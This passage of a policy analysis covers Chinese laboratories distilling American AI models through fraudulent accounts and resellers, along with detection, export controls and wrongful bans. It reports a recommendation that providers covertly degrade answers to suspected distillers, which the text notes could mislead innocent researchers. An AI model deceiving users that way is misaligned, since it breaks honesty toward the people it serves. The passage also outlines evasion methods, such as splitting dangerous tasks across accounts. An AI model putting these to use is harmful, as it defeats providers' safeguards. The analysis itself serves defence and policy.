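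| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek for less than 1%. DeepSeek's requests included questions about dissidents and party leaders, which it wanted answered in a way that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was training its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

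Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It compared network addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the campaign from data collection to launch.

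Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic did not publish the metadata. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and has long argued for tighter export controls, which it says the campaigns justify. Still, the evidence it describes is specific, and a large company would take a considerable risk by making a false claim about identifiable researchers. If Anthropic is right, the laboratories' false accounts hid them less well than they had hoped, but they may avoid the same mistakes now that they know what gave them away.

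Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. The company alleged that people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

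Alibaba's alleged campaign was bigger than the other three combined. It began two months after Anthropic announced better detection and stricter checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters most often abused. Those measures may have helped Anthropic notice the campaign, but they did not prevent it.

An even spread of 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts and 45 days is about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily send. The true rate was probably higher, since some accounts would have lasted only part of the period, but a provider looking for unusually busy accounts might still have missed most of these accounts.

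CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion *tokens*, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text. It says that even a third of this would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model, though a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as much. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, the company, which worried Washington most, got between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax and Moonshot got much more.

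The US government later made broader claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot in February, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot was still distilling Anthropic's models after the accusation, and began distilling the newest one within weeks of its release.

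China rejects these accusations. Its embassy called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations" and said China's progress came from its own efforts, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

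Chinese state media gave a fuller reply to that letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees, but its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and access it had refused, which Tian's point doesn't address.

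### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

A customer can't see which model a reseller sends a request to. The reseller could save money by using a cheap open-weight model and labelling the answer as Claude's or GPT-5's.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular services out of the 17, for a total of 24 combinations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In one test, a kind of fingerprinting, the researchers sent each service a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models to find the closest match.

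In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the fingerprint matched a different model from the one advertised. In another three, it matched the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones. Two of the three services selling GPT-5 seemed to be supplying GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model. When the researchers tested the method on services they had built themselves, it was right 96% of the time.

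Resellers probably cheated less often than the 46% mismatch rate suggests. In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, such as the full GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would give a buyer little reason to complain. The other seven look more like fraud, or at least like carelessness that saved the seller money.

The researchers also gave the official and resold models the same exams. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official API but averaged 37% through the three resellers. The fingerprint test identified the resold model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, although Qian cites the gap in scores as a sign of model swapping. One reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed the fingerprint test but scored 40 percentage points below the official version on a mathematics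 exam. The researchers could not establish the cause, but the resellers may have changed a setting, such as how long the model could reason before it answered.

Some substitutions would be hard for a customer to notice in routine use. The model one service sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The two models score within two percentage points of each other on a set of difficult science questions, though on competition mathematics GPT-4o-mini scores 14% and the Qwen model 3%.

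The audit covered only three services, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend its results to the other 14. It also didn't include Claude, the model at the centre of the Chinese trade. But it is a reason to discount the figures on the market's size, because some people who pay for a frontier model are getting a model they could have downloaded for free.

The laboratories are probably much harder to fool than students. The September advisory says they check the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures by American companies, and the same checks should reveal when a reseller has substituted another model. Such substitution therefore reduces access mainly for ordinary users, whom Anthropic has the least reason to fear.

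### What a reseller can't hide

CNAS divides the information a provider can use into four kinds. Resale affects each one differently:

| Kind of information | Example | What resale does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment card, age of the account | Replaces the customer's details with those of a purchased account |
| Network | Where the request comes from | Replaces the customer's location with the reseller's |
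| Behaviour | How many requests an account sends, and when | Mixes many customers together |
| Content | What the request asks for | Leaves it visible, because the model must read it to answer |

A rule based on location or nationality depends on information about the user that resellers are paid to disguise, while a rule based on conduct can be applied to the content of the request. If someone in Shanghai asks Claude through a reseller to write malware, Anthropic's filters can block the request just as they would block one from a customer in Ohio, without identifying the user and regardless of how many spare accounts the reseller has.

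Providers can also detect a campaign from the content of its prompts, even when each prompt looks innocent on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. If hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of that prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, this suggests that someone is collecting training data.

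Traffic volume alone is much weaker evidence. Team Cymru watched 17 resale servers send 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API in eight days and receive 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the messages, so it could not confirm distillation. Coding assistants often send long files to a model and get short edits in return, so a group of ordinary programmers might produce a similar imbalance.

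Conduct rules also have gaps. The company running the model sees the content, but it may not be the model's developer. Amazon promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it won't share their requests or Claude's answers with Anthropic. A laboratory that spreads its requests over Anthropic, Amazon and Google shows each of them only part of a campaign. Qian adds that a careful attacker could split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces and send them from different accounts.

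Ordinary work is the largest gap in detection, as it is when OpenAI monitors Chinese-owned customers in Singapore. The advisory says MiniMax used Claude's programming agent to write and improve its own internal software. Those requests probably looked like any other company's, and a reseller can hide the customer's name and location. Neither a rule against named actors nor one against whole countries works well in that case, though a country rule at least stops MiniMax from buying openly.

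Conduct rules can also hurt innocent customers. The three agencies recommend that AI companies subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. A researcher who sends a model ten thousand similar questions to test it for bias could be mistaken for a distiller and unknowingly publish false results. An open refusal would be fairer because she could appeal, but a real distiller would then know to switch accounts.

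### A supply chain for rivals or a mass market?

CNAS and Qian agree on many of the facts. CNAS cites Qian's research and acknowledges that resellers have a broad customer base, and Qian accepts that laboratories may be among the customers. They disagree about what the trade mainly is, and therefore about how to respond to it.

CNAS treats resellers as part of a supply chain that lets Chinese laboratories extract American capabilities. In its account, ordinary customers' payments keep the resellers in business, and their requests provide cover. CNAS also notes that the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February used similar methods, which it takes as a sign of a sustained and possibly coordinated effort.

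Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House mistakenly treat the trade as something the laboratories designed. She describes it as a large grey market that serves anyone who wants better or cheaper AI. This would explain the laboratories' similar methods more simply, because three laboratories that bought from the same kind of reseller would look alike even if they had never been in contact.

Qian's account also suggests that laboratories could get data from resellers. A reseller can keep a copy of every request and answer, including long programming sessions in which a customer has confirmed that the code works. Several Chinese developers say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling these records. Qian could not verify this, though collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin do circulate online. If resellers do sell the records, a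 laboratory could train on Claude's answers without opening an account, and Anthropic would find nothing suspicious in the requests because real programmers had sent them.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that payments from cryptocurrency wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after an American company releases a new model. The rise might come from laboratories rushing to distil the model, or equally from hobbyists rushing to try it. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, says its data cannot confirm the cause.

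CNAS argues that the government should help American companies combine the technical signs of distillation that each detects. It proposes official guidance that sharing these signs breaks neither competition law nor the law on private communications. Companies could then pool coded versions of suspicious prompts without revealing what any customer wrote, much as social media companies do with terrorist content. The code would have to give similar results for similar text, since distillers vary their wording. CNAS also wants the NSA to tell companies who is behind anonymous accounts, and wants sanctions on the resellers.

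If Qian is right, sanctions on a few resellers will achieve little more than bans do. CNAS's idea of having the Treasury warn banks about the trade also looks weak, since customers pay through Chinese apps and 40 of the 100 services that Chainalysis surveyed accept cryptocurrency. Qian doesn't set out a programme, but her account points to two priorities. The first is to prevent the use of stolen cards and the abuse of free credits and discounts, which keep the resellers' supply cheap. Providers have a financial reason to do this anyway, and it would raise the price for every blocked user. The second is for AI companies to stop counting account bans and identity checks as strong protection against the worst misuse. A terrorist could buy from the same resellers as a student, so the most important safeguards are those that work without knowing who the user is.

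Qian's description of the market is more convincing. Tens of thousands of servers, open advertising and discounts of 90% suggest a consumer trade, since a few laboratories would not need so many sellers. This weakens the case for sanctioning resellers much more than the case for pooling information, because even in a mass market, a laboratory that wants millions of answers has to request them, and companies that compare their records are more likely to notice.

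## Have access restrictions slowed the organisations they are aimed at?

The best evidence that restrictions on model access have slowed anyone is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026 about two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). People familiar with the developers told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, and that this had delayed both Chinese companies' work.

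### Two slower laboratories

Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Two people told Reuters that it was behind schedule, and one of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to the version of the report in The Business Times. At the time, Z.AI hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, which would mean a total delay of a month or two from all causes.

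Z.AI still had a new model to sell. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that's true, Z.AI's customers lost little by waiting for GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

Moonshot found other models to copy after safeguards slowed it down, according to a source cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The source said the latest Google and Meta models were attractive replacements. Moonshot's loss is therefore the time it spent switching, plus whatever more it could have learned from Claude or GPT than from those models.

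OpenAI and Anthropic had excluded companies in China long before this slowdown, but the distillation campaigns continued. If Reuters' sources are right, the laboratories slowed down when the two American companies got better at recognising and resisting distillation. The country rules may still have helped by forcing the laboratories to use false accounts.

### The November rule on computing power

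Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects a much larger delay if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The gap between its major models, usually about six months, would grow to a year or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, would arrive around the middle of 2027. That forecast concerns access to chips, which the US government restricts separately from access to models.

Chinese developers have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to stop such arrangements from circumventing existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo.

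"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined power. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. A data centre in Spain could rent 500 H100s to Moonshot and stay below the threshold. If it operated as a single system with a site in Portugal that rented Moonshot another 500, the combined 1,000 would exceed the threshold, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

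Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Reuters report came out a week after the rule took effect, so its account of the rule is mostly prediction. But data centres in Asia were already sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to a headline in The Business Times.

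The rule doesn't restrict the use of models, and it removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights. An engineer in Beijing who reaches Claude through a reseller is in the same legal position as before.

Commerce filed the rule on 16 November, far too late to have put GLM-5.5, which was due that month, behind schedule, but one of Reuters' sources said the rule could push the release into 2027. If lost model access caused part of the delay, it therefore most likely accounts for some or all of the first month or two.

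The two companies also depend on different chips. Moonshot rents computing power abroad, and Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive for Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If Moonshot slows down much more than Z.AI over the next year, the chip rule will be the more likely explanation. The comparison would still be imperfect, because moving to unfamiliar chips can also cause delays.

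The two restrictions also reinforce each other. CNAS points out that distillation saves a Chinese laboratory's own computing power, because American servers produce the training data. A laboratory that can no longer distil needs more chips to produce that data itself. Losing access to chips and distillation together could therefore slow a laboratory by more than the sum of the two separate losses, so it may not make sense to ask how many months of delay each restriction caused.

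### Why the effect is so hard to measure

CNAS says that settling how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled answers and once without. Analysts would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered across several American companies' records. They can't get any of these. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result might soon be out of date because the laboratories keep changing their methods.

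Comparing finished models doesn't establish whether Chinese companies used distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests such as SWE-Bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if programming skill is easier to copy, but so would Chinese companies concentrating their limited money and chips on skills that customers pay for.

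Researchers also cannot compare restricted laboratories with unrestricted ones, because the leading American companies exclude all the main Chinese developers, and those developers learn from one another. Once one of them has distilled Claude's abilities into a model and published it, the others can freely distil that model. A laboratory that never used Claude might therefore benefit from another's distillation campaign and be set back when the campaign ends.

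Many factors can contribute to a single model, as Kimi K3 shows. On 22 July, five days after its launch, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also said the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used such chips in Thailand, possibly for training. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Other AI specialists said there was no public evidence for the distillation claim, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

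Because of the June shutdown, the public could use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers from those weeks to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one. Older Claude models were available throughout, and in September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

Everyone who comments on the delays has something at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic want their safeguards to look effective. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance, so it can't easily complain about losing the ability to distil. People inside a late project may prefer to blame Washington rather than their own engineers. The chip rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so anyone who wants it softened has a reason to make its effects sound severe. Reuters' sources were anonymous, so readers can't judge which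 of these motives apply. Z.AI and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

CNAS nevertheless thinks distillation must be valuable, because well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't put so much effort into something that didn't work. It quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has fewer firms selling expert-written training data, which would make answers from American models harder to replace. These are good reasons to believe that cutting off distillation slows a laboratory down, and the Z.AI report fits them, but they don't show how large the effect is.

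### How long does a blocked user have to wait?

A user who isn't building a model, such as a hacker or an ordinary business, can wait for an open-weight model that can do the same work as the restricted one. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. The length of the wait depends on the task.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag for hacking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

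| What the tests measured | How far open-weight models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Various skills, public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Various skills, secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models* |

The secret tests are probably the better guide. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and it will then do better on those questions than on new ones.

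A newer figure looks more favourable to the open models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that this model took 93 days to match an American one. But the figure is for catching up with one particular model, and on a separate index Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

A strong general model can be weak at hacking, a skill that matters for security. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on certain tasks. Within a week of its launch, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI had tested its cyber skills, including turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack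 ability, study shows*, 2026).

Suppose a provider releases a model with a new hacking ability on 1 January and blocks a group from using it. If downloadable models lag by six months, the group can download one with the same ability around 1 July. If the group finds a working reseller on 1 February, the restriction has delayed it by one month. The wait starts again with each new model, so a blocked group may always be behind, but it waits no longer than the lag for any one ability.

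The limit isn't fixed for the Chinese laboratories, because they build the models that everyone else is waiting for. If better safeguards slow Moonshot and Z.AI, the lag will grow, and blocking hackers in Russia will delay them for longer than it does now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the general lag had already widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, though American companies may simply have moved faster.

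A downloadable model can also be hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts doubt that most companies could run it themselves. Those companies would need a cloud provider to host it, which gives the provider some power to refuse customers even though the weights are public. A well-funded intelligence service could presumably buy the necessary machines, but a small criminal group might have to use a weaker model.

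### Who is already using the substitutes?

Chinese open-weight models have become popular well beyond China. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, the Chinese models' share rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model and one from the United Arab Emirates both build on Alibaba's Qwen. The OpenRouter figure overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market because it excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter also makes prices easy to compare, so it probably attracts people looking for cheap models.

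American cloud companies may help to spread Chinese models. In August 2026, a month after the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, Moonshot was in early talks with Amazon, Google and Microsoft about hosting its model Kimi K3, China Money Network reports. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from services based on the model.

State-linked users have also begun to switch. Chinese law enforcement teams have tried DeepSeek and Qwen. According to CNAS, a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek.

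The substitutes are becoming useful for hacking too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on a test in which GLM 5.3, another Z.AI model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Restricting access to American models would not prevent attacks of this kind.

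Yet many of the state-linked hackers and propagandists the companies caught in 2026 were still using ChatGPT or Claude, and some hid their location to do so. They evidently thought the American models were better or more convenient. A ban removes that advantage, which the tests suggest is larger for hacking than for most other work.

### Does denial make a rival stronger?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that keeping technology from China has the opposite of its intended effect. They point out that Chinese models came closer to American ones during three years of increasingly strict chip controls. They think the controls may have forced Chinese companies to build cheaper and more independent technology, which the companies then gave away. Z.AI's data centre, which uses Chinese chips, fits this account, as does the company's claim that it got the performance of a huge model from a much smaller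 one.

CNAS, by contrast, stresses that export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Both accounts can be true, because Graylin and Rosenwasser compare models and CNAS compares chips. Chinese laboratories may have built good models despite the shortage by becoming more efficient, renting chips abroad and distilling American models. Only the greater efficiency supports the argument that denying rivals access makes them stronger. Renting and distilling got around the restrictions, and they worked only while American companies and officials failed to stop them.

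Moonshot expects that losing overseas Nvidia chips would double the time between its major models. That is evidence against the strong version of the argument, that the controls have made Chinese developers self-sufficient. The narrowing gap also doesn't show that the controls helped China, since it might have narrowed faster without them. The next year should provide better evidence, because American companies and the Commerce Department are now restricting both distillation and overseas computing. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, Graylin and Rosenwasser's case will be much stronger.

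Chip restrictions are also an imperfect guide to model restrictions. When the United States stops selling chips to China, Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Refusing Claude to a Chinese shop or factory may have a similar effect, because the business will probably pay a Chinese AI company instead, which can spend the money on research. Refusing Claude to Moonshot, however, takes away a cheap source of training data. A countrywide rule does both, so revenue from new customers may offset some of the harm to Chinese laboratories. The size of that benefit is uncertain, partly because many Chinese businesses would choose a cheaper domestic model even if Claude were on sale.

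### Restrictions from the Chinese side

Beijing also limits its companies' dependence on foreign technology. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying it, although it outperformed the domestic chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China doesn't put racing to build the most powerful AI above all else. Beijing's response also weakens their argument about denial, because it was steering demand towards Chinese chipmakers even while the United States was selling. Past controls may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, but lifting them would not necessarily bring Chinese customers back.

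Chinese companies have mostly sought foreign users for their models, and Z.AI used the June order against Anthropic to attract more of them. If the Chinese government ever told its laboratories to stop publishing their weights, hackers and propagandists in other countries would lose the best future substitutes for American models, though the models already downloaded would stay in use. American restrictions would then limit these groups for longer.

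China's own rules also restrict foreign models. Every AI service open to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the country's internet regulator before it launches, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. If OpenAI or Anthropic dropped its country restrictions, it would still need the Chinese government's approval before it could lawfully offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China.

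## Who is shut out by mistake, and how can the two kinds of restriction be compared?

More than 50 million people live in Venezuela, Syria and Hong Kong, which are missing from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*. Very few of them can be spies or hackers, but the restriction applies to all of them, however they behave.

Small firms and individuals lose the most. Alibaba can buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore, but a three-person software company in Aleppo probably can't do the same. Security staff also lose out. A Hong Kong hospital that wants to check its own software for flaws needs a lawful supplier and a contract, so a reseller is little use to it, though someone who wants to attack the hospital can use one.

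Dissidents may suffer more than the government they oppose. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) describes the loss of American online services as particularly harmful to activists, who depend on secure technology. Peksen's *International Sanctions against Violent Actors* (2022) finds that leaders under sanctions usually spend public money to protect themselves and their supporters, so the harm falls on ordinary citizens. A ministry that loses access to Claude can likewise pay for a substitute more easily than a student can.

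### Do blocked scientists go without?

Many people in blocked countries get access anyway. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, measured how often scientists used ChatGPT to write the abstracts of *preprints*, papers posted online before a journal publishes them. The team had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a program to tell the two versions apart, partly by words such as "delve". They counted a preprint as coming from a blocked country only if none of its authors had legal access.

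By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. This doesn't mean that the block increased use, because Chinese scientists may have wanted more help with English. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found use about two percentage points higher in the blocked ones. They found no significant difference in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major competitor.

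Scientists in Japan and South Korea may still have wanted ChatGPT less than those in China, so use in China might have been higher without the block. The study also predates OpenAI's stricter enforcement in July 2024 and Anthropic's identity checks. But it is good evidence that the early block didn't stop Chinese scientists, a skilled group with strong reasons to publish in English, from using ChatGPT. The people the block did keep out were probably poorer, less technical or more worried about breaking rules.

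### Refusing more than the law requires

*De-risking* is the practice of banks dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each one's risk. In a 2023 strategy, the US Treasury found that the worst affected customers included smaller money-transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send little business through American ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). ICBA's *Treasury calls for response to de-risking* (2023) adds that the practice hampers remittances and pushes money out of the regulated system, and that the cost of compliance is a key cause.

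A bank risks a large fine if it serves the wrong charity but loses only a small fee if it refuses a good one. *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, a briefing by the law firm Davis Polk, criticises the Treasury for playing down the government's own part in this. AI companies face similar incentives, since a free user in a risky country brings in no revenue. Some of the users they refuse go to resellers, and the companies then know much less about them.

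In May 2022, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested 10,093 popular web domains through one home connection in Cuba. They traced where each connection failed so they could tell a website's refusal from censorship by the Cuban government. In *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (2024), they report that 546 of the domains refused Cuban visitors, and that 88% of those gave no useful explanation.

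US law did not require many of these refusals. The government had exempted most free online services and, since 2015, many online courses. But Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi (2024) found in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* that Cubans could not open Zoom, Codecademy or bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers. The researchers blame unclear rules and companies' inexperience with sanctions. For example, the exemption for courses covers material "at the undergraduate level or below" but doesn't define that level. A website can avoid having to interpret the rule by blocking all of Cuba. Gabriel Guerra Bianchi, a photographer in Havana, told TIME that Cubans sometimes can't tell whether a block comes "from here or from there".

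Crude enforcement also reaches people outside the blocked country. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of users in Canada and Belgium who said they had only visited Iran, according to Associated Press' *Slack* (2018). One doctoral student in Canada thought Slack had banned him for his ethnic links to Iran. In *An apology and an update* (2018), Slack denied using nationality or ethnicity and said it relied mainly on network addresses. It restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake and promised to block travellers only while they were in a sanctioned country.

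Even under a country-wide embargo, a company may be able to win an exemption for ordinary users. GitHub, which stores software developers' code, blocked developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019 to comply with US law. It then asked the Treasury for permission to serve Iran. GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a licence that covered free and paid services for individuals and organisations, though the Iranian developers had waited about 18 months for it. GitHub also serves Cuba but still refuses North Korea.

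A block can also outlast the sanctions that prompted it. The United States ended its Syria sanctions programme in mid-2025. Goodwin's *Syria Sanctions Subside; Software, Cloud Service, and Other Export Concerns Remain* (2025) reports that export controls on software and cloud services were still in force that October, so some caution remained reasonable. Google's chat service, Gemini, became directly available in Syria only in September 2026, according to the Syrian state news agency (Deeb, *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*, 2026). That summer, Syrian developers were still asking on OpenAI's forum why the company blocked them. Access Now, a digital rights group, says that technology companies stay wary even after legal barriers are lifted.

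### Banning the wrong account

Actor-level rules lead to different mistakes. An investigator can misread innocent work as an attack, or blame a government for what two students did on their own. A list can also block someone who merely shares a name with a person on it. The US Supreme Court considered such a case in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had compared only first and last names and marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on the Treasury's sanctions list. A car dealer refused to sell to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, because of this.

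Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has the best figures on AI bans. They cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported region, not just state-linked misuse.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

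Bans rose almost eightfold, and the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total, but nobody knows how many of the others were wrong. Many of the banned accounts probably belonged to resellers, who would rather open new accounts than appeal. Some wrongly banned customers may also have switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

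A mistaken ban can also affect the user's colleagues. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that the company sometimes pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, even when a member's own account is in good standing.

### What the Kadi case required

Courts have already had to decide what rights a person on a sanctions list has. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Neither body showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

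In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to Kadi, finding that the EU had breached his rights to defend himself, to effective review by a court, and to property. The judges accepted that the EU didn't have to warn him first, since he could then have moved the money, but held that it had to give him its reasons soon afterwards. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

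The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won again in July 2013. The Court of Justice found most of the reasons specific enough for him to answer, but the EU had produced no evidence to support them. The UN had already removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years. The removal followed a review by an independent ombudsperson, an office that the Security Council created in 2009.

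Under the rulings, governments could still act quickly and in secret, as long as the person could later learn the reasons, respond to them, and have an independent judge check that solid evidence supported at least one of those reasons.

AI companies offer much less. A user whom Anthropic has banned can log in and submit an appeal form to the company's own Safeguards team. According to the help page, replies are slower than normal, and there is no mention of a deadline, a right to see the evidence or an outside reviewer. Business customers can go to arbitration, but under their contract they cannot get compensation for a suspension. Banned users can usually export their data, whereas GitHub does not let users under some trade restrictions download their private code, because it believes the law forbids it.

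A company isn't a government, and losing a chatbot is much less serious than losing access to one's money. With full disclosure, attackers would also learn how the company had caught them. A company could still offer a lighter version of the Kadi safeguards by giving a specific reason soon after the ban, setting a deadline for the appeal, and using an outside reviewer when it bans a whole organisation or publicly names someone. If the US government starts listing people for distillation, the case for the full safeguards will be much stronger, because a government listing can cut someone off from every American supplier at once.

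These safeguards do little for people under a country rule. GitHub lifts a restriction if a user shows that they have no connection with a restricted territory, which helps someone it has wrongly located in Crimea. But if a company excludes Iran, a student in Tehran would still be blocked even if she proved she was harmless.

### The privacy cost

To apply a nationality rule, a provider has to collect documents from everyone, including the people it admits, and those documents could leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. For an exile hiding from her government, a leaked passport could be much worse than losing access to Claude.

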